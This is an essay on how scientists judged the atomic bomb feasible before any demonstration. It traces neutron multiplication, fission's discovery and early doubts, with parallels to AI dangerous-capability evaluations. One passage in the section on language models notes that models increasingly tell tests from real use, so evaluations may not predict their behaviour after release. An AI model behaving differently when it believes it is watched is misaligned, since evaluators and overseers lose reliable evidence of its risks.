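# How scientific communities decide a dangerous capability is real before anyone demonstrates it

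## Accepting a capability before anyone has shown it

A dangerous capability is something that people can make a technology do, whether or not anyone has done it yet, and that could cause grave harm. People usually learn what a technology can do from a demonstration, such as engineers flying an aircraft or chemists making a compound. For a few capabilities, scientists have had to decide before any demonstration, using theory and indirect evidence. When they conclude that people can achieve the capability with known means, they are making a feasibility judgment.

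The atomic bomb is the classic case. In November 1941 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences wrote that the success of a uranium bomb was "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". The first nuclear chain reaction came thirteen months later. Henry Smyth's official American history of the project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* (1945), quotes the committee's sentence. Biologists and cryptographers have since made similar judgments about organisms and computers that did not exist, and researchers now dispute what evidence would justify one about catastrophic capabilities in artificial intelligence (AI).

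### Why not wait for the demonstration

With most hazards, people see what happens, limit the damage and learn from it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that this approach fails for disasters that would end human civilisation or cripple it for good, because nobody could learn from the first mistake. Few capabilities carry that risk, and engineers can test even an atomic bomb in a desert. But according to Smyth, British physicists feared in 1941 that Germany would get the bomb first and win the war within weeks. A German demonstration would have shown that the bomb was possible, but left no time to act on that knowledge.

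David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described the timing problem in general terms. Early in the life of a technology, people know too little about its harms to control them well. By the time they know enough, companies, workers and users depend on the technology and resist control. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson compared this dilemma with about forty years of experience and found it real but less disabling than its starkest versions suggest. Regulators did fairly well where a product was new but did its harm through familiar flows of material or energy, such as air pollutants from combustion. They had more trouble where the causal mechanism was new, or where the capability was diffuse and weakly defined. Uranium fission in 1939 was a new but sharply defined mechanism, while general-purpose AI looks much more like a diffuse capability.

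### Neutrons, fission and the number k

An atom has a small, heavy nucleus made of positively charged protons and uncharged neutrons. Because a neutron has no charge, nuclei do not repel it, and it can travel a long way through matter before it hits one. The number of protons determines the chemical element. Atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons, and physicists call these variants isotopes. Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235, where each number is the total of protons and neutrons. The two isotopes are chemically identical, which makes them hard to separate, but they respond differently to neutrons.

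In fission, a nucleus splits into smaller nuclei and releases energy. In an example from the International Atomic Energy Agency's introduction *What is Nuclear Energy?*, a neutron hits a uranium-235 nucleus, which splits into a barium nucleus and a krypton nucleus and releases two or three more neutrons. These neutrons may split other nuclei, whose neutrons may split still more, in a process called a chain reaction. Uranium-238 cannot sustain a chain reaction.

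Each fission absorbs one neutron and releases two or three, but many of those are lost. In *Statement Of The Problem*, the second chapter of his history, Smyth described four possible outcomes for a neutron. It may escape from the material, uranium may capture it without splitting, an impurity may capture it, or it may cause a fission. The reaction continues only if the fissions release enough neutrons to make up for all the losses. A larger piece loses a smaller share of its neutrons, because neutrons escape through the surface, which grows with the square of the radius, while fission happens throughout the volume, which grows with the cube. The critical mass is the smallest amount of a material in which a chain reaction sustains itself under given conditions.

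The result of the competition depends on the multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. Smyth counted neutrons instead, which gives the same k. If 100 neutrons produce 105 in the next generation, k is 1.05 and the reaction grows. If they produce 99, k is 0.99 and the reaction dies out. After n generations, N neutrons become N × kⁿ.

If k is 1.1, the starting number grows by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, after 50 generations. If k is 0.9, about 0.5 per cent of the starting number is left. Much smaller differences have the same effect if the process runs for longer. Over a thousand generations, a k of 1.01 multiplies the starting number about 21,000 times, while a k of 0.99 leaves roughly 4 in every 100,000. So k is a threshold quantity, a measurable number that determines whether a process dies out or sustains itself.

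### Four claims in one sentence

The sentence "a uranium bomb is possible" can mean at least four things:

- The mechanism is possible in principle: nothing in physics forbids it.
- It works with available means, that is, with materials and skills that people have or can see how to get.
- Someone could do it within a given time and at a given cost.
- Someone will do it.

By the end of 1941, according to Smyth, physicists understood the general theory of the slow-neutron chain reaction in uranium almost completely, but they still had doubts about the numerical constants and the technology. The doubts about technology were large. As of 1940, American producers had made no more than a few grams of uranium metal, and no country had separated the isotopes of any element except hydrogen on a large scale. Even a controlled chain reaction would have been far from a large power source or an explosive.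 Smyth compared that step to the one from the discovery of fire to the manufacture of a steam locomotive.

Time and cost were further unknowns. In 1940, just finding out whether the reaction would work was estimated to take about a year and $100,000. The Academy's committee, which treated success, destructive effect, time and cost as distinct questions, guessed that the country could have a usable number of bombs in three or four years if it made every possible effort. Whether anyone would make that effort was a question of politics and intelligence that neutron measurements couldn't answer. The British knew that Germany had ordered materials for which they could imagine no use except uranium research, and they inferred that Germany was pursuing it.

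Each claim on the list roughly presupposes the ones before it, so confidence can only fall from the first to the last. Someone who gives the mechanism a 90 per cent chance, and the later claims 70, 50 and 50 per cent, each assuming the earlier ones hold, is left with about a 16 per cent chance that all four are true. A physicist who says a bomb is physically possible and an official who says nobody will fund one may both be right, and they can argue for a long time before they notice that they are discussing different claims.

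### Evidence that can come first

Researchers can learn from an accepted theory which quantities matter and how they combine, but the theory alone seldom settles whether a capability is real. In 1940 physicists could in principle calculate the critical size of a uranium device, but they knew the constants so poorly that their estimates differed widely, and the true size might well have been too large to be practical.

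A measured threshold quantity is more useful, because believers and sceptics can argue about whether the measurement is right and which side of the threshold it falls on, rather than whether the idea sounds plausible.

Sometimes researchers can estimate that number with a partial or scaled-down experiment. In 1941 Enrico Fermi and his assistants at Columbia University built an arrangement of uranium oxide and graphite that was too small to sustain a reaction. They counted neutrons inside it and calculated what k would be in an arrangement so large that none leaked out. That autumn they got about 0.87. At face value this was a failure, because only about a tenth of one per cent of the neutrons would remain after 50 generations. Everyone agreed that purer materials and a better layout would raise the figure, but according to the Smyth Report nobody could be certain of getting it above 1. Researchers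 also have to rely on theory to extrapolate from a small experiment to full size, and if the theory is wrong about what changes with size, their conclusion will be wrong too.

Independent recalculation guards against mistakes and wishful assumptions. Physicists at Indiana later repeated Princeton's measurements of how uranium absorbs neutrons, confirming the results and correcting some of them. According to the Nuclear Museum, the American reviewers of 1941 essentially agreed with Britain's MAUD Report, which had already judged a bomb feasible. This agreement would deserve more weight if the two efforts had been separate, but British and American scientists had been exchanging reports and had shared their conviction as well as their calculations. Smyth thought the main importance of their contacts that year lay in "general scientific impressions" rather than accurate data.

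A serious attempt to refute a claim is evidence for the claim if the attempt fails. Doubters could check each of the four fates of a neutron, because any one of the losses could have been large enough to stop the chain reaction. George Pegram, who led the Columbia work, reported in August 1940 that the measurements had not definitely proved a chain reaction possible and were even further from disproving it. That was modest support, and its strength depended on how hard people had looked for a refutation. Supposed refutations need the same scrutiny. Smyth once suggested a method for separating uranium isotopes on a large scale and was told that others had investigated it and considered it impossible. By December 1941, Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley was reporting success with it on a tiny scale.

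### False alarms and missed dangers

A community that has to judge early may raise a false alarm over a danger that doesn't exist or is much smaller than feared, or it may miss a real one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the policy version of this problem the "evidence dilemma": governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

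Failing to prepare for a real danger and preparing for a false one rarely do equal harm. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L if the danger is real, which has probability p. On average, the precaution is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, or p is greater than C/L. If the loss is a hundred times the cost, any probability above one per cent is enough, so people can sensibly prepare for something they expect not to happen. Several AI companies did something like this in 2025. Their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards.

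The rule will justify almost anything when the loss L is enormous and the probability p is little more than a guess. If a community acts on every danger that has a one-per-cent chance of being real, about ninety-nine in a hundred will turn out not to be, and people will be less likely to listen to its next warning. The precaution can also be dangerous itself, as it was when the United States built the atomic bomb. Smyth recalled that by December 1941 Americans regarded spending on uranium that would have seemed enormous a year earlier as an obviously necessary precaution.

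Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s that the consequences of a mistake should affect how much evidence a scientist demands before accepting a claim. They call this the argument from inductive risk. Critics reply that scientists should state a probability and let whoever has to act weigh the consequences. Bostrom also tied decisions to probability, arguing that people must act on their best present estimate, even about a danger that later proves to have been physically impossible. The critics' separation of estimating from deciding is attractive, but it must be hard to maintain on an official panel whose members know what will follow if they say "yes".

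### Who has to be convinced

Scientists came to accept that an atomic bomb would work at different times. A few took the idea seriously very early. In March 1939 Fermi suggested to US Navy representatives that an explosive reaction might be achievable, but warned them that the data might not yet allow accurate predictions. Smyth doubted that Fermi, Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner were any surer of the bomb at the end of 1941 than they had been in 1940. By then, though, many other people had become familiar with the idea and its possible consequences.

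Official panels moved more slowly than the specialists. President Roosevelt's Advisory Committee on Uranium first met on 21 October 1939, with Szilard and Wigner present, according to the Smyth Report. The Academy's committee did not give its firm answer until two years later. The government's decision to spend money was a separate matter. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, forwarded the Academy's conclusion to Roosevelt on 27 November 1941. Roosevelt did not respond until 19 January 1942, and Bush had already started the work by then, according to the Nuclear Museum.

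These groups also wanted different kinds of proof. A specialist might accept a few measured constants and a calculation. The uranium physicists planned to demonstrate one capability as evidence for another. They made a slow-neutron chain reaction their first objective partly because they expected it to persuade the armed forces, and colleagues who still had doubts, that the idea was more than "a pipe dream".

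### Language models, agents and tests

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text, including answers to questions and working software. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections in a neural network, a web of simple processing units, so developers do not write the model's rules by hand. Researchers still poorly understand what goes on inside the trained network. An AI agent is a system, often built around a language model, that carries out tasks with limited human oversight, for instance by operating a computer. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help someone do, something that could cause grave harm.

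Most such evaluations resemble the scaled-down experiment more than the demonstration, since the evaluator wants to learn whether a model could help with an attack without anyone carrying one out. The results are therefore an uncertain guide to what would happen in the world. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release results do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk after release. New abilities sometimes appear without warning, and it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Fermi's group had a theory for calculating k from neutron counts and knew that the threshold was 1, but evaluators have no accepted theory yet for determining which score marks the point where serious harm becomes possible.

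## 1903 to April 1939: from speculation to the measurement of neutrons

People argued about atomic energy for decades before anyone knew how to release it. In 1903 Frederick Soddy, a British chemist who had studied radioactivity with the physicist Ernest Rutherford, called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might need only a detonator. The same year Rutherford joked to a colleague that a wave of atomic disintegration, once started, might turn the whole planet into helium. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects many such remarks from the four decades before 1939. Soddy later estimated that radioactive elements give off nearly a million times as much energy as people had ever obtained from the same weight of matter. But the elements release it over immense periods, and nobody could speed them up. Soddy also noticed that a radioactive atom, unlike a chemical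 explosive, does not set off its neighbors when it breaks up.

In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), people learn to control the rate of radioactive decay, and atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities. Wells set the decisive discovery in 1933, as the physicist Herbert Anderson pointed out in *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard* (1974). Rutherford told an American audience in April 1914 that the prospect did "not at present seem at all promising", because every attempt to change the rate of decay had failed. He later reassured a friend that if atomic disintegration were feasible, it would have happened long ago "on this ancient planet". Soddy and Rutherford hardly differed over how much energy atoms held, but Soddy was convinced that people would find a way to release it, while Rutherford judged the prospect by the methods he knew.

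### Rutherford's "moonshine"

In 1932, at Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge, James Chadwick identified the neutron, and John Cockcroft and E. T. S. Walton built a machine that fired protons at lithium and split its nuclei in two. Newspapers promised boundless energy. Rutherford replied at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in September 1933. In *Nature*, a contributor who signed as A. F. summarised the speech in *Atomic Transmutation* (1933) and called hopes of getting power from such reactions "the merest moonshine". In the version that Badash and colleagues quote, Rutherford limited the claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge", which left open whether other means might work.

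His reason was the energy balance. Each lithium nucleus that split released about 17 million electron volts, far more than the proton had brought. (An electron volt is a very small unit of energy, used for single particles.) But in a 1936 lecture Rutherford explained that only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus. If each proton carries one million electron volts, the machine uses 10¹⁴ electron volts to get back 1.7 × 10⁷, which is nearly six million times as much energy going in as coming out.

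Ernest Lawrence, who was building accelerators at Berkeley, thought the problem was "purely a matter of marksmanship". That was optimistic, because nuclei are tiny targets and they repel protons. Even with much better aim, one splitting would not have set off another, so the accelerator would have had to supply new protons for every reaction. Rutherford's argument was sound for the reactions that physicists then knew how to produce.

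It did not cover neutrons, which nuclei do not repel, and Rutherford seems to have seen this. In the 1936 lecture he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could produce them in quantity with little energy. The Soviet theorist Lev Landau had stated the condition more precisely in 1934. He said that nuclear energy looked like science fiction with charged particles, but that a reaction started by neutrons and releasing more of them would be enough. Other leading physicists were becoming more pessimistic. Niels Bohr, the Danish theorist of the atom who would carry the news of fission to America in 1939, told his country's academy in January 1936 that useful nuclear energy seemed more remote the more physicists learned.

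### Szilard's idea and the missing element

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin for London in 1933, read about Rutherford's speech in the newspapers and wanted to prove him wrong. In Anderson's telling, Szilard was crossing a London street when he realized that an element would sustain a chain reaction if it emitted two neutrons when split by one. Badash and colleagues, however, write that Szilard first took Rutherford a scheme that used alpha particles (helium nuclei) and protons, which missed their targets nearly every time. He later told a friend that he had been "thrown out of Rutherford's office", and this reception may have turned his thoughts to neutrons.

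With neutrons, Rutherford's objection would no longer apply, because the reaction itself would supply the projectiles. But Szilard had not found an element that would react this way. From the spring of 1934 he filed British patent applications on the chain reaction and related ideas. His favourite candidate was beryllium, which physicists wrongly thought unstable, and some of his worked examples needed heavier kinds of neutron that nobody had observed.

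Szilárd assigned the chain-reaction patent to the British Admiralty, which kept it secret, and warned officials of a small but real possibility of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. Badash and colleagues think he wanted to stop others from turning the idea into a weapon. In *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, Grace found it unclear whether he meant to hide the idea or bring it to the military's attention.

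Britain's leading physicists considered Szilard's scheme unworkable. The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that they were right about the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting to make money from his patents.

Szilard kept looking, and became interested in indium because it showed more radioactive forms than it should have after neutrons struck it. He wondered whether the neutrons were splitting it. In 1938 he spent two weeks on experiments in Rochester, New York, and found an explanation that required no splitting. He then gave up on the chain reaction. On 21 December 1938, the day before Anderson's date for the discovery of fission, he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. He explained in his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration* that he "couldn't make the process work".

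By that month Szilard had spent five years failing to make his idea work, and he no longer believed in it. But his failures were evidence only against the elements he had tried, and Weart notes that he had not quite reached uranium. On 26 January 1939 Szilard cabled London to cancel his letter.

### The discovery of fission

Physicists had been splitting uranium without recognising it since 1934, when Enrico Fermi's group in Rome first bombarded it with neutrons. The bombardment produced new radioactive substances, which seemed to come from elements heavier than uranium. By late 1938 researchers had found at least nine half-lives among these substances and assigned six of them to such elements, as Meitner and Frisch (1939) recounted in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*.

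In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were trying to isolate what they thought was radium from bombarded uranium. They used barium, which is chemically similar, to carry it out of solution, and then tried to separate the two. The radioactivity stayed with the barium. Hahn had decades of experience with such methods, and he and Strassmann concluded that the supposed radium was itself barium, an element with little more than half the mass of uranium. They still called this conclusion "a drastic step which goes against all previous experience in nuclear physics" and acknowledged that a series of coincidences might have misled them.

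Hahn wrote to his former collaborator Lise Meitner, who had fled to Sweden. She and her nephew Otto Frisch pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid that a neutron could stretch until it broke in two. They estimated the energy released in two ways, from the mass that would disappear and from the electrical repulsion between the two halves. Both gave about 200 million electron volts, compared with a few electron volts for a chemical reaction and several million for ordinary radioactive decay.

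If their explanation was right, the halves of the nucleus should fly apart with great energy and cause very large pulses in an ionisation chamber, a gas-filled detector that registers the electric charge passing particles release. Frisch saw these pulses in Copenhagen on 13 January 1939 and described the test in *Physical Evidence for the Division of Heavy Nuclei under Neutron Bombardment* (1939).

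### From disbelief to bombs in an afternoon

When Frisch first explained fission to Bohr, Bohr struck his forehead and said, "Oh, what fools we have been!" Bohr then sailed for the United States, and the news spread from Princeton in mid-January. At Columbia University, Anderson already had a suitable ionisation chamber. On 25 January the cyclotron, the laboratory's particle accelerator, was working badly, so he fetched a small radioactive neutron source from another floor. That night he and John Dunning, an associate professor, saw the pulses. Groups in Washington and Baltimore saw them on 28 January. A sceptic with the right detector could check the claim in a day or so, which must have helped physicists accept it so quickly.

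Robert Oppenheimer, the leading theorist at Berkeley, was briefly one of those sceptics. His colleague Luis Alvarez read about fission in a newspaper and soon told him. According to the account that Badash and colleagues quote, Oppenheimer "proved" that fission was impossible with an argument about the energy barrier that holds a nucleus together. A few hours later he saw the pulses from fission on a screen. Within minutes he suggested that fission should release neutrons, and soon he was talking about power and bombs. The pulses were excellent evidence for fission, but he had only reasoning to support his ideas about neutrons and bombs, just as he had for his earlier claim that fission was impossible.

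Many physicists later said that they had thought of bombs at once. Dunning's laboratory notebook is better evidence, because he wrote it at the time. On the night of 25 January he noted "new phenomenon of far reaching consequences" and "Here is real atomic energy!" The next day he added, "Secondary neutrons are highly important!" He meant neutrons that a fission might release, which could make a self-perpetuating reaction possible. He wrote that since 1932–35 he had considered such a reaction a main hope of releasing atomic energy. If so, Szilard and Landau were not the only people who had been waiting for one.

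Physicists accepted fission sooner than they accepted that it might be useful. Newspapers reported the discovery before *Nature* printed Frisch's results, and the review *Nuclear Fission* (1940) recalled that many felt "pretty sure" of its lasting importance within the first few weeks of 1939. Yet physicists at the California Institute of Technology treated it purely as a scientific problem, and nobody there pursued it. Frisch did not think of secondary neutrons. When his colleague Christian Møller suggested a chain reaction, Frisch concluded that fission must release too few neutrons, since deposits of uranium still existed. Rutherford's remark about the ancient planet relied on the same reasoning. The survival of the deposits is decent evidence that uranium ore does not explode where it lies, but much weaker evidence about purified uranium arranged to explode.

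### Fermi's ten per cent

Fermi had arrived at Columbia in January 1939 as a refugee from Fascist Italy. Szilard, who was also in New York, feared that Germany would build a bomb and wanted physicists to keep any discovery of secondary neutrons secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!" when Isidor Rabi, a Columbia professor, spoke to him at Szilard's request.

Szilard and Rabi went to ask Fermi why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that someone could then make a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". He said he would get excited if a doctor gave him a ten per cent chance of dying from pneumonia. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while he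 took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

The exchange comes from recollections that Szilard taped many years later. The typed transcript in Szilard's *America 1938 through November 1940* matches the published text almost word for word, but both depend on his memory. It is also unclear what the ten per cent referred to. In an exhibit by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), Anderson recalled that Fermi thought the fragments would quite likely release some extra neutrons. Weart writes that Fermi doubted there would be enough to sustain a reaction. If Szilard remembered the number correctly, it was probably the chance of a chain reaction.

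Rabi objected to the word "remote" but did not dispute Fermi's estimate. By 29 January Fermi had listed experiments to find out whether the neutrons existed.

### Counting the neutrons

The fragments of a split uranium nucleus have too many neutrons for their size, so there was reason to expect them to shed some. Confirming this by measurement was difficult because physicists had to use neutrons to cause the fissions, then detect the few new neutrons among the many they had supplied.

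Szilard and Walter Zinn solved this by splitting the uranium with slow neutrons and looking for fast ones coming out. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend to rent a gram of radium, and had a block of beryllium sent from England. The radium and beryllium together made a source of comparatively slow neutrons, which paraffin wax slowed further. The detector picked up only fast neutrons. A sheet of cadmium, which absorbs slow neutrons, could shield the uranium from the source.

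On 3 March 1939, Leo Szilard and Walter Zinn ran the experiment at Columbia. The detector registered about 5 pulses a minute when cadmium kept slow neutrons from reaching the uranium, and about 50 when they removed the cadmium. They attributed the extra 45 to fast neutrons from the uranium, and they repeated the test with lead in place of the cadmium as a control.

To find the number of neutrons per fission, Szilard and Zinn also had to know how many fissions occurred. They counted 45 a minute in a thin layer of uranium oxide weighing 0.13 grams, which implied about 800,000 a minute in the main sample of 2,300 grams. After allowing for the small share of neutrons that the detector could catch, they arrived at "about two" neutrons per fission (Szilard and Zinn, 1939, *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons*). They called this "only a rough estimate" because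 the detector's sensitivity varied considerably with neutron energy. Szilard later remembered that when he saw the neutrons, he knew the world "was headed for trouble".

Fermi, Anderson and a graduate student, H. B. Hanstein, were working on another floor with a different method. Szilard pointed out that their source gave off energetic neutrons, which might knock extra neutrons out of a nucleus without splitting it. Fermi didn't think this was a serious worry, but he borrowed Szilard's source and repeated the measurements. Uranium still emitted more neutrons than it absorbed.

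In Paris, Hans von Halban, Frédéric Joliot and Lew Kowarski ran an experiment that Anderson considered essentially the same as Fermi's. Their announcement in *Nature* on 18 March that fission released neutrons undid Szilard's attempt to persuade physicists to withhold their results. On 22 April they published a figure of 3.5 neutrons per fission, and within days German scientists alerted their government.

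The true average is about 2.5, so the Columbia estimate of 2 was somewhat low and the Paris estimate of 3.5 much too high. The difference mattered because the multiplication factor k equals the number of neutrons per fission multiplied by the share of them that cause another fission. For k to reach 1, that share must be half with 2 neutrons per fission, 40 per cent with 2.5, and about 29 per cent with 3.5. Weart writes that the Columbia estimate made a chain reaction appear "only barely possible", while the Paris estimate left much more room for neutrons to be lost.

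Still, the experiments showed that fission releases neutrons, very probably more than one on average. If the number had been below one, no improvement in purity or size could have produced a chain reaction. The groups' agreement was persuasive because they used different methods, although the two Columbia teams shared a neutron source and exchanged results before publication. In May, Adler and von Halban (1939) wrote in *Control of the Chain Reaction involved in Fission of the Uranium Nucleus* that the number was high enough to make a self-perpetuating reaction "seem possible".

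Nobody yet knew what share of the neutrons would go on to cause fissions in a real mass of uranium. Anderson later judged none of the early experiments "really conclusive". That summer, in *Neutron Production and Absorption in Uranium*, Anderson, Fermi and Szilard (1939) were still asking whether uranium emitted more neutrons than it absorbed, and by how much. Physicists also could not tell from the neutron count whether a reaction would run fast enough to explode, or how much uranium it would take. Bohr had suggested in February that slow neutrons split only the rare isotope uranium-235, but physicists did not confirm this until 1940.

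## April 1939 to spring 1940: why many physicists still doubted a bomb

By late April 1939, physicists agreed that fission releases neutrons, very probably more than one on average, but they still disagreed about whether a bomb was possible. For another year they argued about what happened to those neutrons, which kind of uranium mattered and whether anyone could collect enough of it. In the United States, hardly anyone was doing the experiments that might have settled the argument.

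### Where the neutrons go

After the neutron counts of spring 1939, physicists knew roughly how many neutrons each fission released, but not how many of those would escape, be captured by uranium without causing fission, be captured by impurities, or cause another fission. Smyth listed these four possibilities in *Statement Of The Problem*.

A larger mass of uranium would let a smaller share of neutrons escape, but it would not reduce capture relative to fission, because both occur throughout the material and increase together. If uranium captured neutrons much more often than it split, no amount of it would sustain a chain reaction.

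The speed of the neutrons was another problem. Fission releases fast neutrons, but slow ones are the most likely to split uranium-235. As neutrons slow down, they pass through intermediate speeds at which uranium-238 readily captures them. Physicists hoped to avoid this capture with a moderator, a light material such as water or carbon that slows neutrons through collisions. But moderators and the impurities in them also absorb some neutrons. Smyth wrote that many impurities had to be kept to a few parts per million at most, and nobody had produced carbon nearly that pure in quantity.

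Rough values were not good enough, as an invented example shows. If each fission releases 2.5 neutrons and 80 per cent of them survive each of the three kinds of loss, k is 2.5 × 0.8³, or 1.28, and the reaction grows. If only 70 per cent survive each loss, k is 2.5 × 0.7³, or about 0.86, and the reaction dies out.

Physicists in 1939 could not have told those two cases apart. Mark Chadwick reports in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) that uncertainties in the nuclear data often exceeded 25 to 50 per cent even at the start of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme of 1942 to 1945. In the summer of 1940, people commonly put the critical size of a bomb between one and a hundred kilograms of uranium-235, and Smyth called such figures guesses.

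### Bohr's objection

Niels Bohr had a more specific reason for doubt, based on his suggestion in February that slow neutrons split only the rare isotope uranium-235. On 16 April 1939, at Princeton, he discussed the possibility of a bomb with George Placzek, Eugene Wigner, John Wheeler and others.

Bohr's objection depended on physics that he and Wheeler published in part in September 1939. In natural uranium, nearly every nucleus that a fast neutron meets is uranium-238, which seldom splits unless the neutron carries more than about a million electron volts. Collisions soon bring most neutrons below that energy, and uranium-238 then captures many of them. With a moderator, slow neutrons might split enough uranium-235 to keep a reaction going, but the reaction would build up too slowly for a violent explosion, because the uranium would heat up and the reaction would stop before it got very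 far. A bomb would therefore need a substantial amount of uranium-235 separated from the uranium-238.

Bohr thought it preposterous to expect a bomb. Badash and colleagues quote him as saying, "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb."

Bohr was right about uranium-235, as experiments confirmed a year later, and right that separating it would be an enormous job. He had only a very rough estimate of the effort required, and he wrongly assumed that no country would make it. The American project eventually cost about two billion dollars. He also had no figure for how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, and he did not allow for plutonium, an element that physicists later made from uranium-238 and could separate by ordinary chemistry.

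### An argument in public

Two weeks after the Princeton discussion, the American Physical Society met in Washington, and this time Bohr raised the alarm. He insisted that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 was theoretically possible and could destroy everything for many miles around a laboratory. If a separation process that Lars Onsager of Yale had suggested worked well, there might be enough of the isotope to wreck New York City.

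According to Badash and colleagues, physicists seem to have agreed in dismissing the idea of blowing up the world, but they were divided over whether a bomb was practical. One newspaper reported a debate over whether experiments would "blow up 2 miles of the landscape". Wendell Furry of Harvard called the idea of blowing up the world "eyewash". He agreed that a mass of uranium-235 a yard across would "tear a very large hole in the landscape", but thought it very unlikely that anyone would produce one.

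At Princeton, Bohr had doubted that anyone could get the material. In Washington he described what the material might do, which was consistent with that doubt. A reporter who heard only the Washington remarks could easily have concluded that the leading authority on fission expected a bomb.

Other physicists separated the two questions similarly. George Pegram of Columbia told the Navy in March that he thought the chance of an explosive was small, but that someone had to look into it. Szilard was much more confident that an explosion was possible. At the end of March he wrote to a colleague that a bomb would very likely be too heavy for an aeroplane, though a boat could probably carry it.

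### Peierls publishes, and Britain hesitates

In June 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a German-born theorist at Birmingham, derived a formula for critical mass. Francis Perrin in France had already made a cruder calculation, in which a mass just below the critical size behaved very differently from one just above it. Peierls suspected that Perrin's approximations had produced this sudden change, but his own, better theory also had a sharp threshold.

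Peierls then hesitated to publish because he did not want to draw attention to a dangerous subject. He went ahead once he was convinced that ordinary uranium had a negligible chance of sustaining the reaction and that nobody was likely to separate enough uranium-235. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Sir Rudolf Peierls's Interview*, recorded in 1979, he said that Otto Frisch had persuaded him with the help of Bohr and Wheeler's paper. That paper appeared three months after Peierls wrote his own, but according to Mark Chadwick, Peierls cited it in a note added in proof. He may therefore have merged two memories in the interview.

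Mark Chadwick credits Peierls with realising in 1939 that a fast chain reaction was possible in uranium-235, but Peierls recalled that a pure separated isotope had seemed like "a sort of science fiction situation" and that intuition would have suggested a critical size of tons. His paper gave no figure for the critical mass. He and Frisch put numbers into the formula only later, when Frisch asked what would happen with the pure isotope, and this led to their memorandum of March 1940.

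British officials had at first moved quickly. The physicist G. P. Thomson gave uranium an even chance of becoming a power source and a far smaller chance of becoming an explosive, but he thought a slim chance still deserved investigation. On 26 April 1939, four days after the Paris group published its neutron count, a minister asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain all the Belgian uranium they could.

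By September the mood had become more doubtful. Henry Tizard, the government's chief scientific adviser, thought nobody could make a bomb. The Oxford physicist Frederick Lindemann seldom agreed with Tizard, but he had already pressed his friend Winston Churchill to tell the air minister the same thing. The two rivals' agreement must have impressed officials, although neither man had a measurement that ruled out a bomb. James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, was somewhat more hopeful that autumn, but uranium research was in danger of ending altogether.

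### The mistake about water

Fermi and Szilard made the opposite error. In the spring of 1939 they worked with Herbert Anderson on a mixture of uranium and water, with the water as moderator. They found that the uranium emitted more neutrons than it absorbed, and concluded that such a system would sustain a chain reaction. "We actually thought that we had shown this," Szilard recalled in *America 1938 through November 1940*.

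Then Placzek visited and told them they were wrong. They had compared the neutrons that uranium emitted with those it absorbed, but water absorbs neutrons too. Using less water would reduce that loss, but the uranium would then capture more neutrons without splitting, so reducing either loss would increase the other.

Placzek recommended helium as the moderator, but helium is a gas, and Fermi found the idea so impractical that he called it "Placzek's helium" from then on. Fermi kept looking for a better arrangement of uranium and water. Szilard gave up on water and began to think about graphite, a form of carbon.

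The measurement was sound, but Fermi and Szilard had drawn a conclusion about the whole system from a neutron balance that left out one of its parts. They believed that conclusion until Placzek, who had not worked on the experiment, looked at it. If he had not visited, they might have built something that could not work, and physicists might have taken its failure as evidence that no chain reaction was possible in natural uranium.

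In early July Szilard made some simple calculations and found graphite very promising. He wrote to Fermi that they should stop measuring each constant in detail and try to collect enough graphite and uranium to build a reacting system. Fermi replied coolly that he had calculated the case of a uniform mixture of the two, and that the carbon would have to absorb extremely few neutrons for it to work. Szilard knew that separate lumps of uranium would work better and thought Fermi must know it too, so he took the reply as a sign that Fermi was not serious. Pegram said that little could usefully be done before the autumn.

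### Einstein's letter and six thousand dollars

Szilard and Wigner worried that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. Szilard remembered that Albert Einstein knew the Belgian queen, so he and Wigner drove to Long Island to find him. Einstein had not heard that a chain reaction might be possible, but he understood the implications at once. The plan to warn Belgium grew into a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, which Szilard drafted and Einstein signed.

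In the letter Einstein warned that a single bomb, carried into a harbour by boat and exploded there, "might very well destroy the whole port" and some of the land around it. He added that such bombs might prove too heavy for aircraft. He suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone to keep the government informed and help the physicists find private funds, but he did not ask for federal money.

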